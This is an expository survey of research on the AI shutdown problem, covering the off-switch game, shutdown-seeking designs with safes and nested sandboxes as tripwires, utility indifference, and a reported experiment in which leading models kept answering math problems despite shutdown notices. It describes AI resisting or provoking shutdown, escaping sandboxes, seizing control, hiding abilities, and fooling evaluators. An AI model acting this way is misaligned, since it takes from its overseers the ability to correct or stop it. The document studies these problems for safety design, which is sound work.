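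In a discussion of the paper on the forum LessWrong, a critic replied that AI systems may well judge the whole future by the values they have now. If so, the coffee robot again has a reason to switch off tonight. Its present goal covers what happens to the office tomorrow, and switching off is a means to that goal, whatever the robot would want tomorrow. The timing argument works better against an agent that cares only about satisfying whichever goal it has at the time.

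Corruption can also start inside the AI system. Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, points out that AI agents are physical systems whose belief updating can go wrong, and that a sufficiently advanced agent would probably realize this. A robot that suspected such a fault might shut itself down before acting on beliefs it no longer trusted. But it would also have reason to distrust its decision to shut down, because that decision came from the same suspect process.

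### The off-switch game

Even a robot that works as intended may learn that its next action could do serious damage. The off-switch game, a model by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, formalizes this case. In it, a robot tries to do what is good for a person without being sure what that is.

Suppose the robot's route runs through a laboratory. If the laboratory is empty, the delivery is worth +10 to the person. If an experiment is running, the robot will ruin it, which is worth −20. The robot assigns a probability of 0.6 to the laboratory being empty and 0.4 to an experiment running. Chance determines the case before the robot chooses, and only the person knows the result. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) models this chance event as a first move by a player called Nature. The robot then goes ahead, switches itself off, or defers to the person, who stops it only if the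 delivery would do harm.

| Robot's choice | Laboratory empty (0.6) | Experiment running (0.4) | Expected value |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Go ahead | +10 | −20 | −2 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Defer | +10 | 0 | 6 |

Deferring is worth 6 more than switching off and 8 more than going ahead. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues measure the incentive to defer by the gap to the next-best option, here 6. They prove in Theorem 1 that if the person is rational, this gap is never negative, and it is positive whenever the robot thinks the action could turn out either good or bad. A robot with a reliable person to ask therefore has no reason to switch *itself* off.

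If the person has gone home, the robot can only go ahead, which is worth −2, or switch itself off, which is worth 0, so it switches itself off. It doesn't value being off in itself. It needs to believe that going ahead would do more harm than good, that stopping would avoid the harm, and that it has no safer option and nobody to ask. It must also believe that stopping would cause no harm of its own, because otherwise being off would be worth less than 0.

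The robot may also switch itself off when the person is there but has poor judgment. Suppose she makes the wrong decision with probability *e*, whatever is happening in the laboratory. Deferring is then worth

0.6 × 10 × (1 − *e*) − 0.4 × 20 × *e* = 6 − 14*e*

Once she is wrong more than about 43 percent of the time, this falls below 0 and the robot does better by stopping without asking her.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use a more forgiving model, in which the person errs mostly when little is at stake. They represent the robot's belief about the action's value by a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and prove (Theorem 2) that:

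incentive to defer = σ² × (responsiveness) − |μ| × (probability of being overruled)

Responsiveness is the average rate at which the person's probability of allowing the action rises with the action's value. The robot gains more from asking when it is less certain and when her decisions follow that value more closely. The subtracted term is what the robot would lose if she overruled its best guess at random. If the result is negative, the robot decides without asking her, going ahead if μ is positive and switching itself off if it is negative.

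Designers can't fix this by making the robot as uncertain as possible, because a robot with no idea what people want is of little use to them. The model also assumes that the person's decision is the robot's only source of information. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues concede that a robot with another source might disable its switch, learn from that source, and only then decide whether to stop.

### Why the robot might not ask

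Neth argues that the guarantee in Theorem 1 depends on strong assumptions. The robot has to maximize expected utility, be certain that it will revise its beliefs by the standard rule of probability (*conditionalization*), and have perfect access to the person's preferences.

In Neth's main example, an AI assistant called Rob is deciding whether to book a hotel for Alice. Rob thinks the booking's value to her is equally likely to be anything from −10 to 90, so booking without asking is worth 40. If her answer is sure to be right, asking first is worth 0.9 × 45 = 40.5, because Rob won't book in the one case in ten where she would dislike the hotel. But Alice's answer may be misleading, because the line is noisy or she is lying, perhaps to herself. If the probability of a misleading answer is *e*, asking is worth 40.5 − 41*e*. Once *e* is above about 1.2 percent, Rob does better to book without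 asking.

When Rob defers to Alice, he learns her answer but also gives up the option of booking after she says no. Deferring is therefore not covered by a theorem that Good published in 1967, which says that free information can't make an agent foreseeably worse off if the agent maximizes expected utility and is certain to conditionalize. When Alice's answer misleads 2 percent of the time, Rob would book even after she said no if he were free to choose.

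The other two assumptions can fail as well. An agent whose decision theory gives extra weight to the worst outcomes may refuse free information because it might be misleading. An agent that isn't certain to conditionalize may refuse it too, and exact conditionalization takes so much computation that real systems will at best approximate it.

Neth accepts that Rob is right to ignore someone who is often wrong, provided Rob's initial beliefs about Alice are reasonable. But the game was supposed to spare designers from specifying exactly what people want, and now they have to specify the right initial beliefs about what people want, which is presumably as difficult. Neth's argument is a good objection to the claim that deference is guaranteed. It leaves open how often a well-built robot would fail to defer, though Neth sees no reason to think such failures would be extremely rare.

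Rob starts out confident that the booking is good, so Neth worries that robots like it will go ahead without asking. The laboratory robot starts out expecting harm, so it is more likely to stop without asking when the person is unreliable. It also tolerates far more human error than Rob (43 percent against 1.2 percent) because a correct answer is worth 6 to it and only 0.5 to Rob.

### A request as evidence

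*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) considers what happens when people speak first instead of waiting for a robot to ask, and starts with the example of Thorstad's dog. The dog would rather eat something it has found, but once Thorstad tells it to drop the thing, it would rather drop it. The dog has an *unconditional* preference for eating and a *conditional* preference, given the request, for not eating.

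According to Thornley's first theorem, an agent that prefers its shutdown button to stay unpressed will try to prevent anyone from pressing it. The theorem concerns unconditional preferences. Thorstad adds an earlier step in which a person may ask the agent to shut down. A credible request should change the agent's beliefs, because the person asking may have seen a danger that the agent missed.

Suppose the coffee robot expects a day's work to be worth 10, with a one-in-a-thousand chance of a disaster worth −1,000. Running is worth about 9, so it prefers to stay on. Now someone asks it to shut down. Suppose people make this request in 90 percent of the cases where a disaster is coming and in 1 percent of the cases where none is. The probability of disaster rises to about 8 percent, and running is now worth about −73. The robot should now prefer to be off, and should help free its off button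 if the button is stuck.

Thorstad also identifies an effect on what the agent values. After a request, an agent that cares about respecting people's wishes will see a difference between pressing its button and blocking it, even if everything that follows is the same. Such an agent violates Indifference to Attempted Button Manipulation, one of Thornley's six conditions, so the theorem does not apply to it.

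Both effects depend on the agent's concern for people. If the robot cares only about cups of coffee, and the disaster would leave the coffee machine intact, it won't count the −1,000. It will learn from the request only that someone is about to press the button, which is a reason to guard the button. The request must also be good evidence of danger. If people were just as likely to make it on safe days as on dangerous ones, the robot could learn nothing about danger from it.

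Thorstad replies that anyone who expects AI systems to be so unconcerned, or so confused about what people want, has to argue for it. He says that an agent that doesn't always do what people want is still very different from one that causes a catastrophe after an emphatic warning, just as his dog is disobedient but will not eat him. This is a fair point about the burden of proof, but it doesn't show that AI systems *will* have the concern that his argument needs. The comparison also gives him limited support, because people have far more experience with dogs than with AI systems.

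His argument is also about shutdown requests meant to prevent catastrophe. If the manufacturer wants to shut the robot down to save money, the request is not evidence of a disaster, and only respect for the manufacturer's wishes would give the robot a reason to comply.

### How many goals favor staying on

The cases so far are exceptions to the claim that self-preservation helps with most goals, but Gallow questions the claim itself. He imagines a superintelligent agent, Sia, whose desires are drawn at random from all possible desires, and asks what she would probably choose. For any two options with different expected consequences, infinitely many possible desires favor one and infinitely many favor the other. A random draw gives neither option an advantage, so Sia is no more likely to choose survival than shutdown.

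Gallow does find that, in general, Sia is more likely to choose options that leave less to chance, preserve her desires, and give her more choices later. Staying on usually gives an agent more choices later, but it also leaves more to chance. In an online exchange about a draft of the paper, Gallow wrote that he had no idea which of these two tendencies would be stronger in a particular decision.

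In the same exchange, Gallow said critics should challenge how he assigns probabilities to desires. That does look like the weak point, because nobody picks a robot's goal at random from every possible ranking of outcomes. Gallow acknowledges the idea that training an agent for a task makes it more likely to want to do that task, but sets it aside for the sake of argument. A robot trained to fetch coffee probably has a goal related to coffee, and until the coffee arrives, such a goal usually favors staying on.

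Sharadin argues in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* that whether an action promotes a goal always depends on which other action we compare it with. Doing A *rather than* B promotes a goal if success is more probable given A than given B. He rejects the natural view that an action promotes a goal if it makes success more probable than doing nothing would, because doing nothing could then never promote a goal. Sometimes it does, as in his example of a job applicant who will get the post only by not pestering the department.

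Sharadin uses this against the claim that almost any superintelligent agent has a reason to acquire extreme amounts of resources, and says that the argument can be adapted to other dangerous behavior. It fits self-preservation well. If the old coffee robot would otherwise leave the office with no robot, staying on promotes its goal, since the chance of coffee is 0.9 instead of 0. But staying on doesn't promote the goal if the alternative is a trustworthy successor with a 0.98 chance of bringing the coffee. So we can't tell whether a goal favors survival without specifying what would happen otherwise. In the ordinary case, where nobody else will bring the coffee, the robot still has a reason to stay on.

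### When the reason disappears

The same dependence on alternatives makes an instrumental reason for stopping fragile. If someone orders another cup, the successor breaks down or the police catch the intruder, the robot has a reason to run again. In a passage that Sharadin quotes, Bostrom warned against relying on instrumental values to keep a superintelligent system safe. A system that cooperates only as a means to another goal will stop cooperating when something else serves that goal better.

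The laboratory robot's behavior can change greatly while its goal stays the same. On Monday it thinks there is a 60 percent chance that the laboratory is empty, nobody is around to ask, and it switches itself off. On Tuesday it is 99 percent sure that the laboratory is empty, and a person who makes the wrong decision one time in ten is standing by the switch. Going ahead has an expected value of 9.7 and deferring to her about 8.9, so the robot goes ahead without letting her decide. It also has a reason to disable the switch if doing so has no drawbacks.

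A robot with a final goal of being off would want to shut down on both days. News about the laboratory, the successor or the intruder might affect how easily it could reach its switch, but not whether it valued being off. Other goals could outweigh this one, but the robot would still have it and would act on it whenever they no longer did.

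## Shutdown as the final goal, by design

Some designers like the idea of a robot whose final goal is to be off, because it would have no reason to stop people from switching it off. But a robot with only this goal would shut down instead of doing its tasks. *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024) describes an agent that seeks shutdown immediately as fairly safe but not very useful.

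Goldstein and Robinson would therefore place an AI whose only final goal is shutdown in what they call an unfriendly environment, where it can't shut down until it has finished useful work or gained a dangerous ability. They call this approach "beneficial goal misalignment," whereas most attempts to make an AI's goals safe try to match them to human goals, which are hard to state. The AI's goal is no use to anyone else, but its designers arrange things so that it has to do something useful to achieve it. Similarly, shoe shop staff who care about their wages and not about shoes still have to sell shoes to get paid.

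### A safe, a website and a locked room

Suppose the designers fear that an AI will learn to hack. Goldstein and Robinson suggest keeping its shutdown button in a safe that can be opened only by cracking cryptographic codes, and offering the AI access in exchange for completed tasks. As long as it can't hack, it can reach the button only by working. If it learns to hack, it opens the safe and switches itself off before using the skill on anything else.

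If designers are worried about an AI gaining internet access, they can tell it to shut down by a particular procedure and post that procedure on a website. An AI that gets online will find the procedure and follow it. If a robot should stay in one place, the designers can keep it in a locked room with a single door and put a clearly marked shutdown button on the other side.

In another example, which needs no lock, the designers give an AI the goal of shutting down but also order it not to, so that it can reach its goal only by learning to disobey. This seems the weakest of the designs, because it relies on the AI's obedience, which the designers are unsure of, and because the AI could also get what it wants by persuading someone to withdraw the order.

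A barrier also has to match the danger it stands for. A well-made cryptographic code is much harder to break than a typical company network, where a stolen password may be enough, so an AI could become a dangerous hacker and still be unable to break the code. Making the barrier too weak is less harmful, because an AI that shuts down too early only leaves its work undone. Goldstein and Robinson think designers can learn from that failure and try again.

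### Specifying the goal and knowing when to stop

Goldstein and Robinson claim three benefits for their proposal, one of which is that shutdown is easier to specify than most goals. To train an AI by reward, designers must decide what they want and then write a reward that captures it, and both steps can go wrong. In one case they mention, designers wanted an AI to stack Lego blocks and rewarded it for the height of the second block's bottom face, but the AI flipped the block over instead. Another AI was supposed to pick up a simulated ball, but learned to hover its hand in front of the ball, which made the human judges think it had grasped the ball.

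Shutdown is at least easier to describe than human flourishing, and the training is simple in outline. The designers place a shutdown button in the training environment and give the AI a large reward whenever it presses the button. The same final goal would work for an AI that runs a business and one that writes software, because only the work that earns access to the button differs.

But part of the difficulty remains, because somebody still has to judge whether the AI has done the work well enough to earn the button. An AI that cares only about the button has a strong incentive to make poor work look good, and it could fool the evaluator as the hand hovering in front of the ball did. Goldstein and Robinson also accept that training may instill a different goal from the one the reward was meant to teach.

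The second benefit Goldstein and Robinson describe is that the AI won't keep checking whether it has succeeded. An agent that has made its paperclips can keep counting them forever, but an agent that has shut down can't do anything. An agent that is still running also can't easily believe by mistake that it is off. Here Goldstein and Robinson borrow Descartes's argument that anything that thinks can be certain it exists. If shutdown means that the agent no longer exists, an agent that is still thinking knows that it hasn't shut down.

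Any excessive caution would have to come before the attempt. An AI might fear that people would never give it another chance if its first attempt failed, so it might try to disempower them first. Goldstein and Robinson reply that this plan would itself be risky. Suppose pressing the button now works 95 percent of the time. Seizing control first would make the press almost certain to work, but people would block the takeover 20 percent of the time. The AI does better to press now, because seizing control first would lower its chance of success to about 80 percent. The reply is a good one for an AI that people could probably block, but an AI whose takeover would succeed 99 percent of the time would do better to seize control first.

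### Work or escape

The third claimed benefit is that shutdown would act as a tripwire. Operators who monitor an AI for dangerous abilities have to know what to look for, and the AI may hide those abilities. A shutdown-seeking AI would use a dangerous ability to reach its shutdown button, so the operators would learn of the danger when the AI shut down. Conitzer points out that, unlike the target of an ordinary tripwire, this AI aims to set it off.

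Whether it does so depends on how escaping compares with working. Let being off be worth 1 to the AI, with a daily discount factor of 0.99. The operators offer to open the safe after ten days' work, and the AI thinks there is a 90 percent chance that they will. The offer is worth 0.9 × 0.99¹⁰, or about 0.81. If the AI spends every day trying to crack the safe instead, with a 0.1 percent chance of success each day, its expected value is

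(0.001 × 0.99) ÷ (1 − 0.99 × 0.999) ≈ 0.09

So the AI works. As it gets better at cracking safes, the comparison changes:

| Daily chance of cracking the safe | Value of endless attempts | Value of ten days' work | Better plan |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| 0.1% | 0.09 | 0.81 | Work |
| 1% | 0.50 | 0.81 | Work |
| 5% | 0.83 | 0.81 | Escape |
| 10% | 0.91 | 0.81 | Escape |

The two plans are equally good for the AI when its chance of cracking the safe is about 4.4 percent a day. At 4 percent a day, it would have about a 70 percent chance of opening the safe within a month, but it would still choose to work, so the operators would get no warning. A generous offer therefore makes the tripwire less sensitive, even though it makes the AI more useful. The AI also has to trust the operators. If it thought they would open the safe only one time in ten, ten days' work would be worth about 0.09, no more than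 trying to crack the safe at the lowest skill level in the table.

The AI's incentive to work also depends on how much it discounts the future. With no discounting, endless attempts are worth 1, because one will eventually succeed, and the offer is worth only 0.9. With a discount factor of 0.9999, endless attempts are worth 0.91, still more than the offer's 0.90.

This changes if the AI can return to its escape attempts when the operators don't switch it off after it works. Without discounting, working first is worth 0.9 + 0.1 × 1 = 1, the same as escaping. Even slight impatience favors work, because ten days' work will probably get the AI switched off, while the attempts would take a thousand days on average. So a patient AI will work if working doesn't take away its chance to escape later, but that is awkward for a designer to guarantee.

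### Conitzer's two sandboxes

Conitzer's 2026 design runs the AI inside two nested *sandboxes*, software enclosures that limit what a program can reach. A simple, fast and reliable off button sits between them. The designers make the outer sandbox as hard and slow to escape as they can. They deliberately make the inner one weak, just strong enough that an AI able to escape it would begin to worry them.

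In Conitzer's design, the AI communicates with people through a narrow channel, such as text messages. Its primary goal is to shut itself down with the button, and its secondary goal, if it fails at that, is to be helpful. Its instructions also describe leaving the outer sandbox as the wrong way to shut down. In Goldstein and Robinson's design, the AI works to earn access to the button. Conitzer allows for that kind of bargain, but an AI with a secondary goal of being helpful would work even if nobody had promised it anything.

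The inner sandbox should have an exit for each ability that worries the designers. For internet access, Conitzer suggests a public website, whose address the AI knows, that opens the sandbox or shuts the AI down as soon as anyone visits it. This exit may also catch an AI that has learned to manipulate people, since it could persuade someone to visit the page. Another exit could be a set of puzzles about what other people believe and want, as long as they are easier than manipulating a real person. If an AI can manipulate its users through the text channel but still can't reach the button, the inner sandbox was too strong.

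Conitzer also considers the worry that the AI will spend all its time on escape attempts and none on helping. Whether it would depends on what "primary" means. If *any* chance of shutdown outranks any amount of helpful work, the AI should never stop trying to escape. To avoid this, the secondary goal of helping must be able to outweigh a small enough chance of shutdown.

Suppose the AI values shutdown 100 units more than carrying on, and each day it spends on escape attempts loses it 1 unit of value from its work. It initially thinks there is a 50 percent chance that it can solve the puzzles and that, if it can, each day's attempt has a 50 percent chance of success. After five failures, its chance of success the next day is about 1.5 percent, so another day's attempt is still worthwhile. After six, the chance is below 0.8 percent, and the AI should stop trying and return to its work.

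Conitzer recommends puzzles that an AI will either solve right away or never solve, partly because people might come to depend on the AI if it took years to get out.

### What the theorem assumes

Conitzer also sets out conditions under which the design would guarantee safety. Imagine scoring an AI on every relevant ability and writing the scores as a list. With only two abilities, hacking and persuasion, an AI might score (6, 3). Conitzer calls such a list a *capabilities vector*, and one vector is strictly lower than another if every score in it is lower. The informal theorem assumes that for every dangerous vector *c* there is a strictly lower vector *a* such that:

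- (a) an AI with abilities *a*, or anything above *a*, can break out of the inner sandbox;
- (b) people will at some point try out an AI with abilities *b*, between *a* and *c*, and finish evaluating it before they try a more powerful one;
- (c) that AI will immediately break out and press the button;
- (d) people will then immediately stop creating stronger AIs.

If all four hold, nobody ever creates a dangerous AI. The proof is by contradiction. Suppose somebody has created a dangerous AI with abilities of (8, 4), and that abilities of (5, 2) are enough to leave the inner sandbox. By (b), people had already tried a weaker AI, perhaps one at (6, 3). By (a) it could break out, by (c) it did so and pressed the button, and by (d) people then stopped. So nobody built the AI at (8, 4), which contradicts the assumption that somebody did.

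Without (a), some dangerous ability has no exit. An AI at (1, 9) is a skilled manipulator that can barely hack, so it can't use an exit whose lock requires a hacking score of 5. It needs a separate exit that requires persuasion and almost no hacking. The designers have to identify every dangerous ability in advance to build an exit for each one.

Without (b), a laboratory might go from an AI at (4, 1) to one at (8, 4) in a single step. The new AI may well press the button too, but it would already be dangerous when it gave the first warning.

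Without (c), an AI could leave the inner sandbox but doesn't, perhaps because training gave it some other goal. Its operators can't tell it from an AI too weak to escape, so they build a stronger one. Without (d), people ignore the warning.

Conitzer calls these assumptions rather strong and offers the theorem mainly to show how hard it is to make the design foolproof. The theorem relies heavily on assumption (d). If people would always stop at the first warning, ordinary tests for dangerous abilities might protect them almost as well, provided the AI did its best in the tests. The shutdown goal adds a reason for the AI to reveal what it can do, which is why (c) matters so much.

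A weaker claim is that adding the shutdown goal to other safety methods never makes things worse. Conitzer doesn't think even this can be proved in general, because an unrestrained AI might happen to turn out well. The claim is also doubtful because the goal gives an AI new reasons to misbehave.

### Provoking people to press the button

*Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) studies an agent that pursues an ordinary goal until someone presses its shutdown button and then gets its reward from being off. Theorem 2 in the paper shows that if this reward is high enough, the agent will accept a loss on its ordinary goal to make someone more likely to press the button.

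For example, suppose an office robot's ordinary work is worth 10, and there is a 10 percent chance that someone switches it off even if it behaves well. Pouring coffee on the carpet would reduce the value of its work to 8 but raise the chance of shutdown to 90 percent. If being off is worth *c*, good behavior is worth 9 + 0.1*c* and the carpet plan is worth 0.8 + 0.9*c*. The robot ruins the carpet once *c* exceeds 10.25. A more capable agent might do something much worse, because people built the off button to be pressed in emergencies.

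Goldstein and Robinson's AI values its ordinary work only as a way to get shut down, so it will provoke people into shutting it down whenever that works better. They see this as a problem of designing the environment, and suggest a "slow shutdown" for an AI that misbehaves. The operators would reduce its computing power until it was almost off, leaving it too little to manipulate anyone or speed up the shutdown, and keep it there for a while.

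In the earlier example, ten days' work was worth 0.81 to the AI. If misbehaving gives it a 95 percent chance of being switched off the next day, misbehaving is worth 0.94, so the AI misbehaves. If the shutdown takes sixty days instead, misbehaving is worth about 0.52, so the AI does the work. An AI that doesn't discount the future would misbehave in both cases, because misbehaving would be worth 0.95 and working 0.9 regardless of the delay.

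A slow shutdown must also be credible to the AI. If the AI does something frightening enough, people will want it off immediately, and an AI that knows this has a reason to frighten them. Goldstein and Robinson argue that a decisive objection would have to show that no effective environment is possible, but this demands too much of critics. When they argue for trying again after a failure, they assume that failures do little harm, as when an AI that should draw cute animals draws disturbing ones. If an AI could cause a blackout to get attention, its designers might not be able to try again so easily.

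Another of their answers is to use shutdown-seeking AIs only during development. Developers would test their methods on these AIs and then deploy systems with other goals, which wouldn't keep asking users to switch them off. This avoids what they call the safety tax, meaning the useful work people give up for safety. But it also removes the tripwire from the systems people use.

### Shutting down in the wrong way

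An AI may also learn a goal that is close to shutdown but not the same. If training rewards it for pressing a shutdown button, it may come to care about the button itself. It would then have a reason to disconnect the button so that it could keep pressing it without shutting down. Goldstein and Robinson suggest building the goal deeper into the reward system, for instance with the negative rewards that Martin and colleagues studied. Conitzer would instead give the AI the goal of shutting itself down by pressing the button. This is better than either aim alone, because an AI that cared only about being off might choose a destructive way to shut down, and one that cared only about the button might stay on.

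An AI that wants to be off permanently also has a reason to prevent anyone from turning it back on, and the surest way might be to disable the people who could. The temptation to do this seems greater with a permanent shutdown goal than with a temporary one, although Goldstein and Robinson think permanent goals may lead to fewer precautions. A restart would matter much less to the AI if it could still reach the shutdown button and press it again. Rewarding each shutdown separately wouldn't solve the problem. Goldstein and Robinson warn that an AI might then try to maximize the number of times it shuts down, and such an AI would want people to restart it as often as possible.

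What the AI regards as itself matters too, and not only when it identifies with all its copies. Goldstein and Robinson add that an AI might think it dies when it splits in two, or whenever it changes at all, in which case it could reach its goal without stopping. An AI with access to a bomb might blow itself up along with everyone nearby. To prevent this, Conitzer suggests giving the AI a quick, harmless button that is easier to reach, and drawing on research into AI systems that change their surroundings as little as possible. That should deal with an AI that only wants the easiest way to shut itself down, but a button that stops one copy won't satisfy an AI that wants every copy gone.

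An AI told that it must produce enough paperclips to earn its shutdown might also create helper AIs to run parts of the factory, and these need not share its goal of shutting down. Goldstein and Robinson reply that an AI designing another AI faces the same risks as a human designer, so it would have a reason to make its helpers safe, perhaps by giving them shutdown goals too. This reply is only half convincing, because the AI needs its helpers to behave only until it has earned its shutdown. What they do to anyone after that doesn't affect its goal, so it has no reason to make them safe for people in the long run.

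### Staying on too long

Conitzer doesn't want an AI to delay shutting down when it can, because it may do harm in the meantime. It might first make large changes in the world so that its shutdown plan and backup plans could not fail. Or its earlier training might have taught it to complete every objective it receives, so that it would postpone shutdown, its primary goal, until it had achieved its secondary goal as fully as possible. Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) found in *ShutdownMod* that present AI agents, which have no shutdown goal, sometimes postpone a verified shutdown request to finish their work. A fast button and an instruction to shut down quickly both help, but only if the AI follows the instruction.

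A mistake in the reward can also cause delay. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, study what happens when a reward function treats steps toward a goal as valuable in themselves. The mistake is easy to make when an AI learns rewards from people's choices. Someone who dislikes vegetables may pick them over ice cream to be healthy, but the AI may conclude that they enjoy vegetables.

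Marklund and colleagues' model has three states. The agent waits in a common state, passes through an intermediate state with a reward of −1, and reaches a goal with a large reward, after which it has to wait again. Suppose the goal's reward is 20 and the wait averages 100 steps. A full round then takes 102 steps and earns 19, or about 0.19 per step. If the reward function mistakenly gives +1 for the intermediate state, staying there forever appears to earn 1 per step, while a full round appears to earn only about 0.21 per step. So the agent stays there, where its true reward is −1 per step, the worst possible result. They prove that even slightly confusing means with ends has this effect if the goal is valuable enough and the wait is long enough.

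They then apply the idea to an agent that its designers want to shut down. If it gets credit for approaching shutdown, it may stay on to keep collecting the credit. Suppose a robot gets 10 for pressing its off button and, by mistake, 0.2 for every step it spends standing beside it. With a discount factor of 0.99 per step, standing there forever is worth 0.2 ÷ 0.01 = 20, which is more than 10, so it never presses the button. Even this small error is enough because the robot can collect the final reward only once but can collect the credit for being close indefinitely. A shutdown-seeking AI is especially prone to this failure because nothing comes after success, which is also what keeps it from checking endlessly.

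The shutdown case is a thought experiment, and the theorem applies only to the three-state model. But something similar has happened in video games. Marklund and colleagues describe an agent that played *Montezuma's Revenge* using rewards learned from people. It had to climb a ladder to fetch a key, but it climbed to the top rung and stayed there.

Designers could reward only the button press itself, though training is usually slower when rewards are rare. They could also use a known method for adding hints without changing which behavior is best. That method helps with hints they add deliberately, but it is less clear what would remove hints that an AI picks up from human choices.

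### Other AIs and the operators

An AI with a shutdown goal could also have reason to delay if many similar AIs share that goal. *Evidential decision theory* judges an action by what it indicates about the world, including things the action doesn't cause. Suppose two AIs reason so similarly that each expects the other to make the same choice. Each has a 90 percent chance of shutting itself down unaided and a 99 percent chance if the other helps. Helping takes a day, which reduces the value of shutdown by 1 percent. Under evidential decision theory, helping is worth about 0.98, because it indicates that the other AI will help too, while not helping is worth 0.9. *Causal decision theory* counts only what an action brings about. By that standard, helping just wastes a day, since it doesn't make the other AI help.

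Conitzer worries that an AI that could already shut itself down might therefore act in the world to help other AIs first. Functional decision theory, another rival to causal decision theory, may imply the same behavior. The suggested fix is to make the goal "to shut yourself down without outside help from other AIs." Help from another AI would no longer count toward the goal, so the AI would gain nothing by trading favors. Conitzer grants that the scenario may seem fanciful for present systems, but thinks people are likely to misjudge how a much more sophisticated AI would reason.

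The human operators may be the bigger problem. When an AI shuts itself down, they lose a useful machine, so they have a reason to restart it with a stronger barrier. Goldstein and Robinson count these repeated attempts as an advantage because each shutdown teaches designers something. Conitzer considers them dangerous because operators may strengthen the inner sandbox without first finding out how the AI got out, which ignores the warning. If they keep doing so, the inner sandbox may become as strong as the outer one, and the AI may break through the outer one first and escape into the world.

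Conitzer advises studying each shutdown before going further, and restarting only if the findings justify it. No choice of final goal can make operators follow this advice, especially if their competitors don't. Any safety method that relies on stopping an AI at the first bad sign has the same weakness. When shutdown is the AI's final goal, this weakness also affects its incentives, because an AI that expects its operators to move the shutdown button out of reach has less reason to work for them.

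### An agent that does not care about the button

The main alternative is *utility indifference*, which aims at an agent that neither seeks nor avoids shutdown. *Utility indifference* (Armstrong, 2010) begins with a person who has a finger on a detonator, ready to destroy an AI at the first sign of betrayal. This gives the AI a reason to seize the detonator or control the person, but it would have no such reason if it were indifferent to the explosion.

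The carpet example shows how this could work. If being off is worth exactly 10, the same as ordinary work, the robot gains nothing from provoking a press or from preventing one. But the value of its work changes as it learns more, so a fixed number won't keep it indifferent for long. Soares and colleagues examine a version that adds a correction to the reward for being off. For each action *a*, the correction is

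(expected ordinary utility if nobody presses, given *a*) − (expected shutdown utility if somebody presses, given *a*)

After the correction, the agent expects the same utility whether or not somebody presses the button. It won't give up even a little utility to change the chance of a press, and it still shuts down if the button is pressed.

Soares and colleagues found two serious faults in this design. First, the agent has no reason to preserve its own ability to shut down. Second, if it writes software for heavy construction machines, it won't accept even the slightest inconvenience to make them stop when someone presses the button.

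The other fault is that the agent has an incentive to shut itself down when it gets bad news, because it behaves as if nobody will ever press the button. Suppose it gets 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. Watching the coin is worth 5. But if it builds a mechanical arm that presses the button on tails, the button stays unpressed only on heads, so the agent values this plan at 10. It therefore builds the arm and causes its own shutdown whenever the coin lands tails, although it was supposed not to care whether the button was pressed.

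Goldstein and Robinson concede that indifference would avoid the manipulation problem, but they think the exact balance it needs would be much harder to train than a plain reward for shutting down. The AI they propose may resist attempts to remove its shutdown goal, because losing that goal would make it less likely to shut down. Indifference was meant to remove this drawback.

Newer designs are meant to keep the neutrality without the faults. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) proposes a way to modify any goal so that the agent accepts changes to it, and claims this works even for an agent aware of its own existence. Thorstad discusses work by Carissa Cullen and colleagues, who trained simple agents to have no preference between longer and shorter runs. In a small grid world, these agents learned to collect coins efficiently whatever the length of the run, and to choose between lengths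 more or less at random.

Thorstad objects that this neutrality makes an agent forgo large gains. In one of his examples, an agent can press a button that extends its run from two steps to five, which gives it time to collect both coins on the grid. An ordinary agent presses the button, but a neutral agent often doesn't, and it would be just as likely to stop early if the longer run offered a thousand more coins.

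## How trained AI systems respond to shutdown

The office robots described so far have whatever goals their designers gave them. Today's AI systems get their goals, if they have any, from training, and nobody can read those goals directly from the finished model. Whether a system seeks, accepts or resists shutdown depends largely on how its training carries over to situations that training didn't cover.

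### What training leaves open

In the video game CoinRun, an agent was trained with a reward for reaching a coin that was always at the end of the level. When researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the end. "Reach the coin" and "reach the end" had fitted the training equally well, and the agent had learned the wrong one. Krakovna and Kramar (2023) use this example in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* to introduce the *training-compatible goal set*, the set of all goals that fit an agent's training. They then ask how many of those goals favor shutdown in a new situation.

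Suppose an office robot has trained only on the ground floor and goes upstairs for the first time. It can switch itself off or stay in any of three rooms indefinitely. Its goal happens to assign a one-time value of 5 to switching off, and 0.3, 0.2 or 0.1 to each step spent in the three rooms. With a discount factor of 0.9, staying in the best room is worth 0.3 ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 3, which is less than 5, so the robot switches itself off.

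If we swap two of the numbers, so that the best room gives 5 per step and switching off gives 0.3, staying in that room is worth 50 and the robot stays on. The new goal fits the training as well as the old one, because nothing on the ground floor has changed. Making the same swap with either of the other two rooms also keeps the robot on, so for every goal that favors shutdown there are three that favor staying on.

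With *n* such rooms, at least *n*/(*n* + 1) of the goals avoid shutdown, which is 75 percent for three rooms and 99 percent for ninety-nine. If training is equally likely to produce any goal in the set, the robot will probably avoid shutdown. The proof also assumes that the robot cares enough about the future, that it can't return to any situation from its training, and that no reward is negative. The last assumption excludes a robot that switches itself off to escape a penalty for running. Krakovna and Kramar call these simplifying assumptions and hope later work will relax them.

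Thorstad rejects the assumption that all these goals are equally likely. Someone who comes across an unattended albino snake for the first time will normally leave it alone, because they have learned that stealing is wrong. If the assumption held for AI systems, a goal that favored walking away would be no more likely than a matching goal that favored stealing the snake. The chance that a system would walk away would then be at most one half, and each further option would lower it. Thorstad argues that leading AI systems instead learn what theft is and apply that to new cases, and that they could learn to honor shutdown requests in the same way.

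This is a good objection to the figures of 75 and 99 percent, which come from counting goals. But it doesn't show that a system will learn the right lesson about shutdown. The CoinRun agent also applied what it had learned to a new case, and it had learned the wrong thing. Thorstad accepts that training may include too little experience with shutdown requests. Experiments are needed to find out how well present systems apply what they have learned to new cases.

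### A math test with a shutdown notice

Thorstad describes an experiment in which Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues (2026) gave thirteen leading AI models a list of math problems to request one at a time. Partway through, each model received a notice that its next request would trigger a script to shut it down. The researchers counted a model as resisting if it still managed to answer later problems. According to Thorstad, the three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted 88 to 95 percent of the time.

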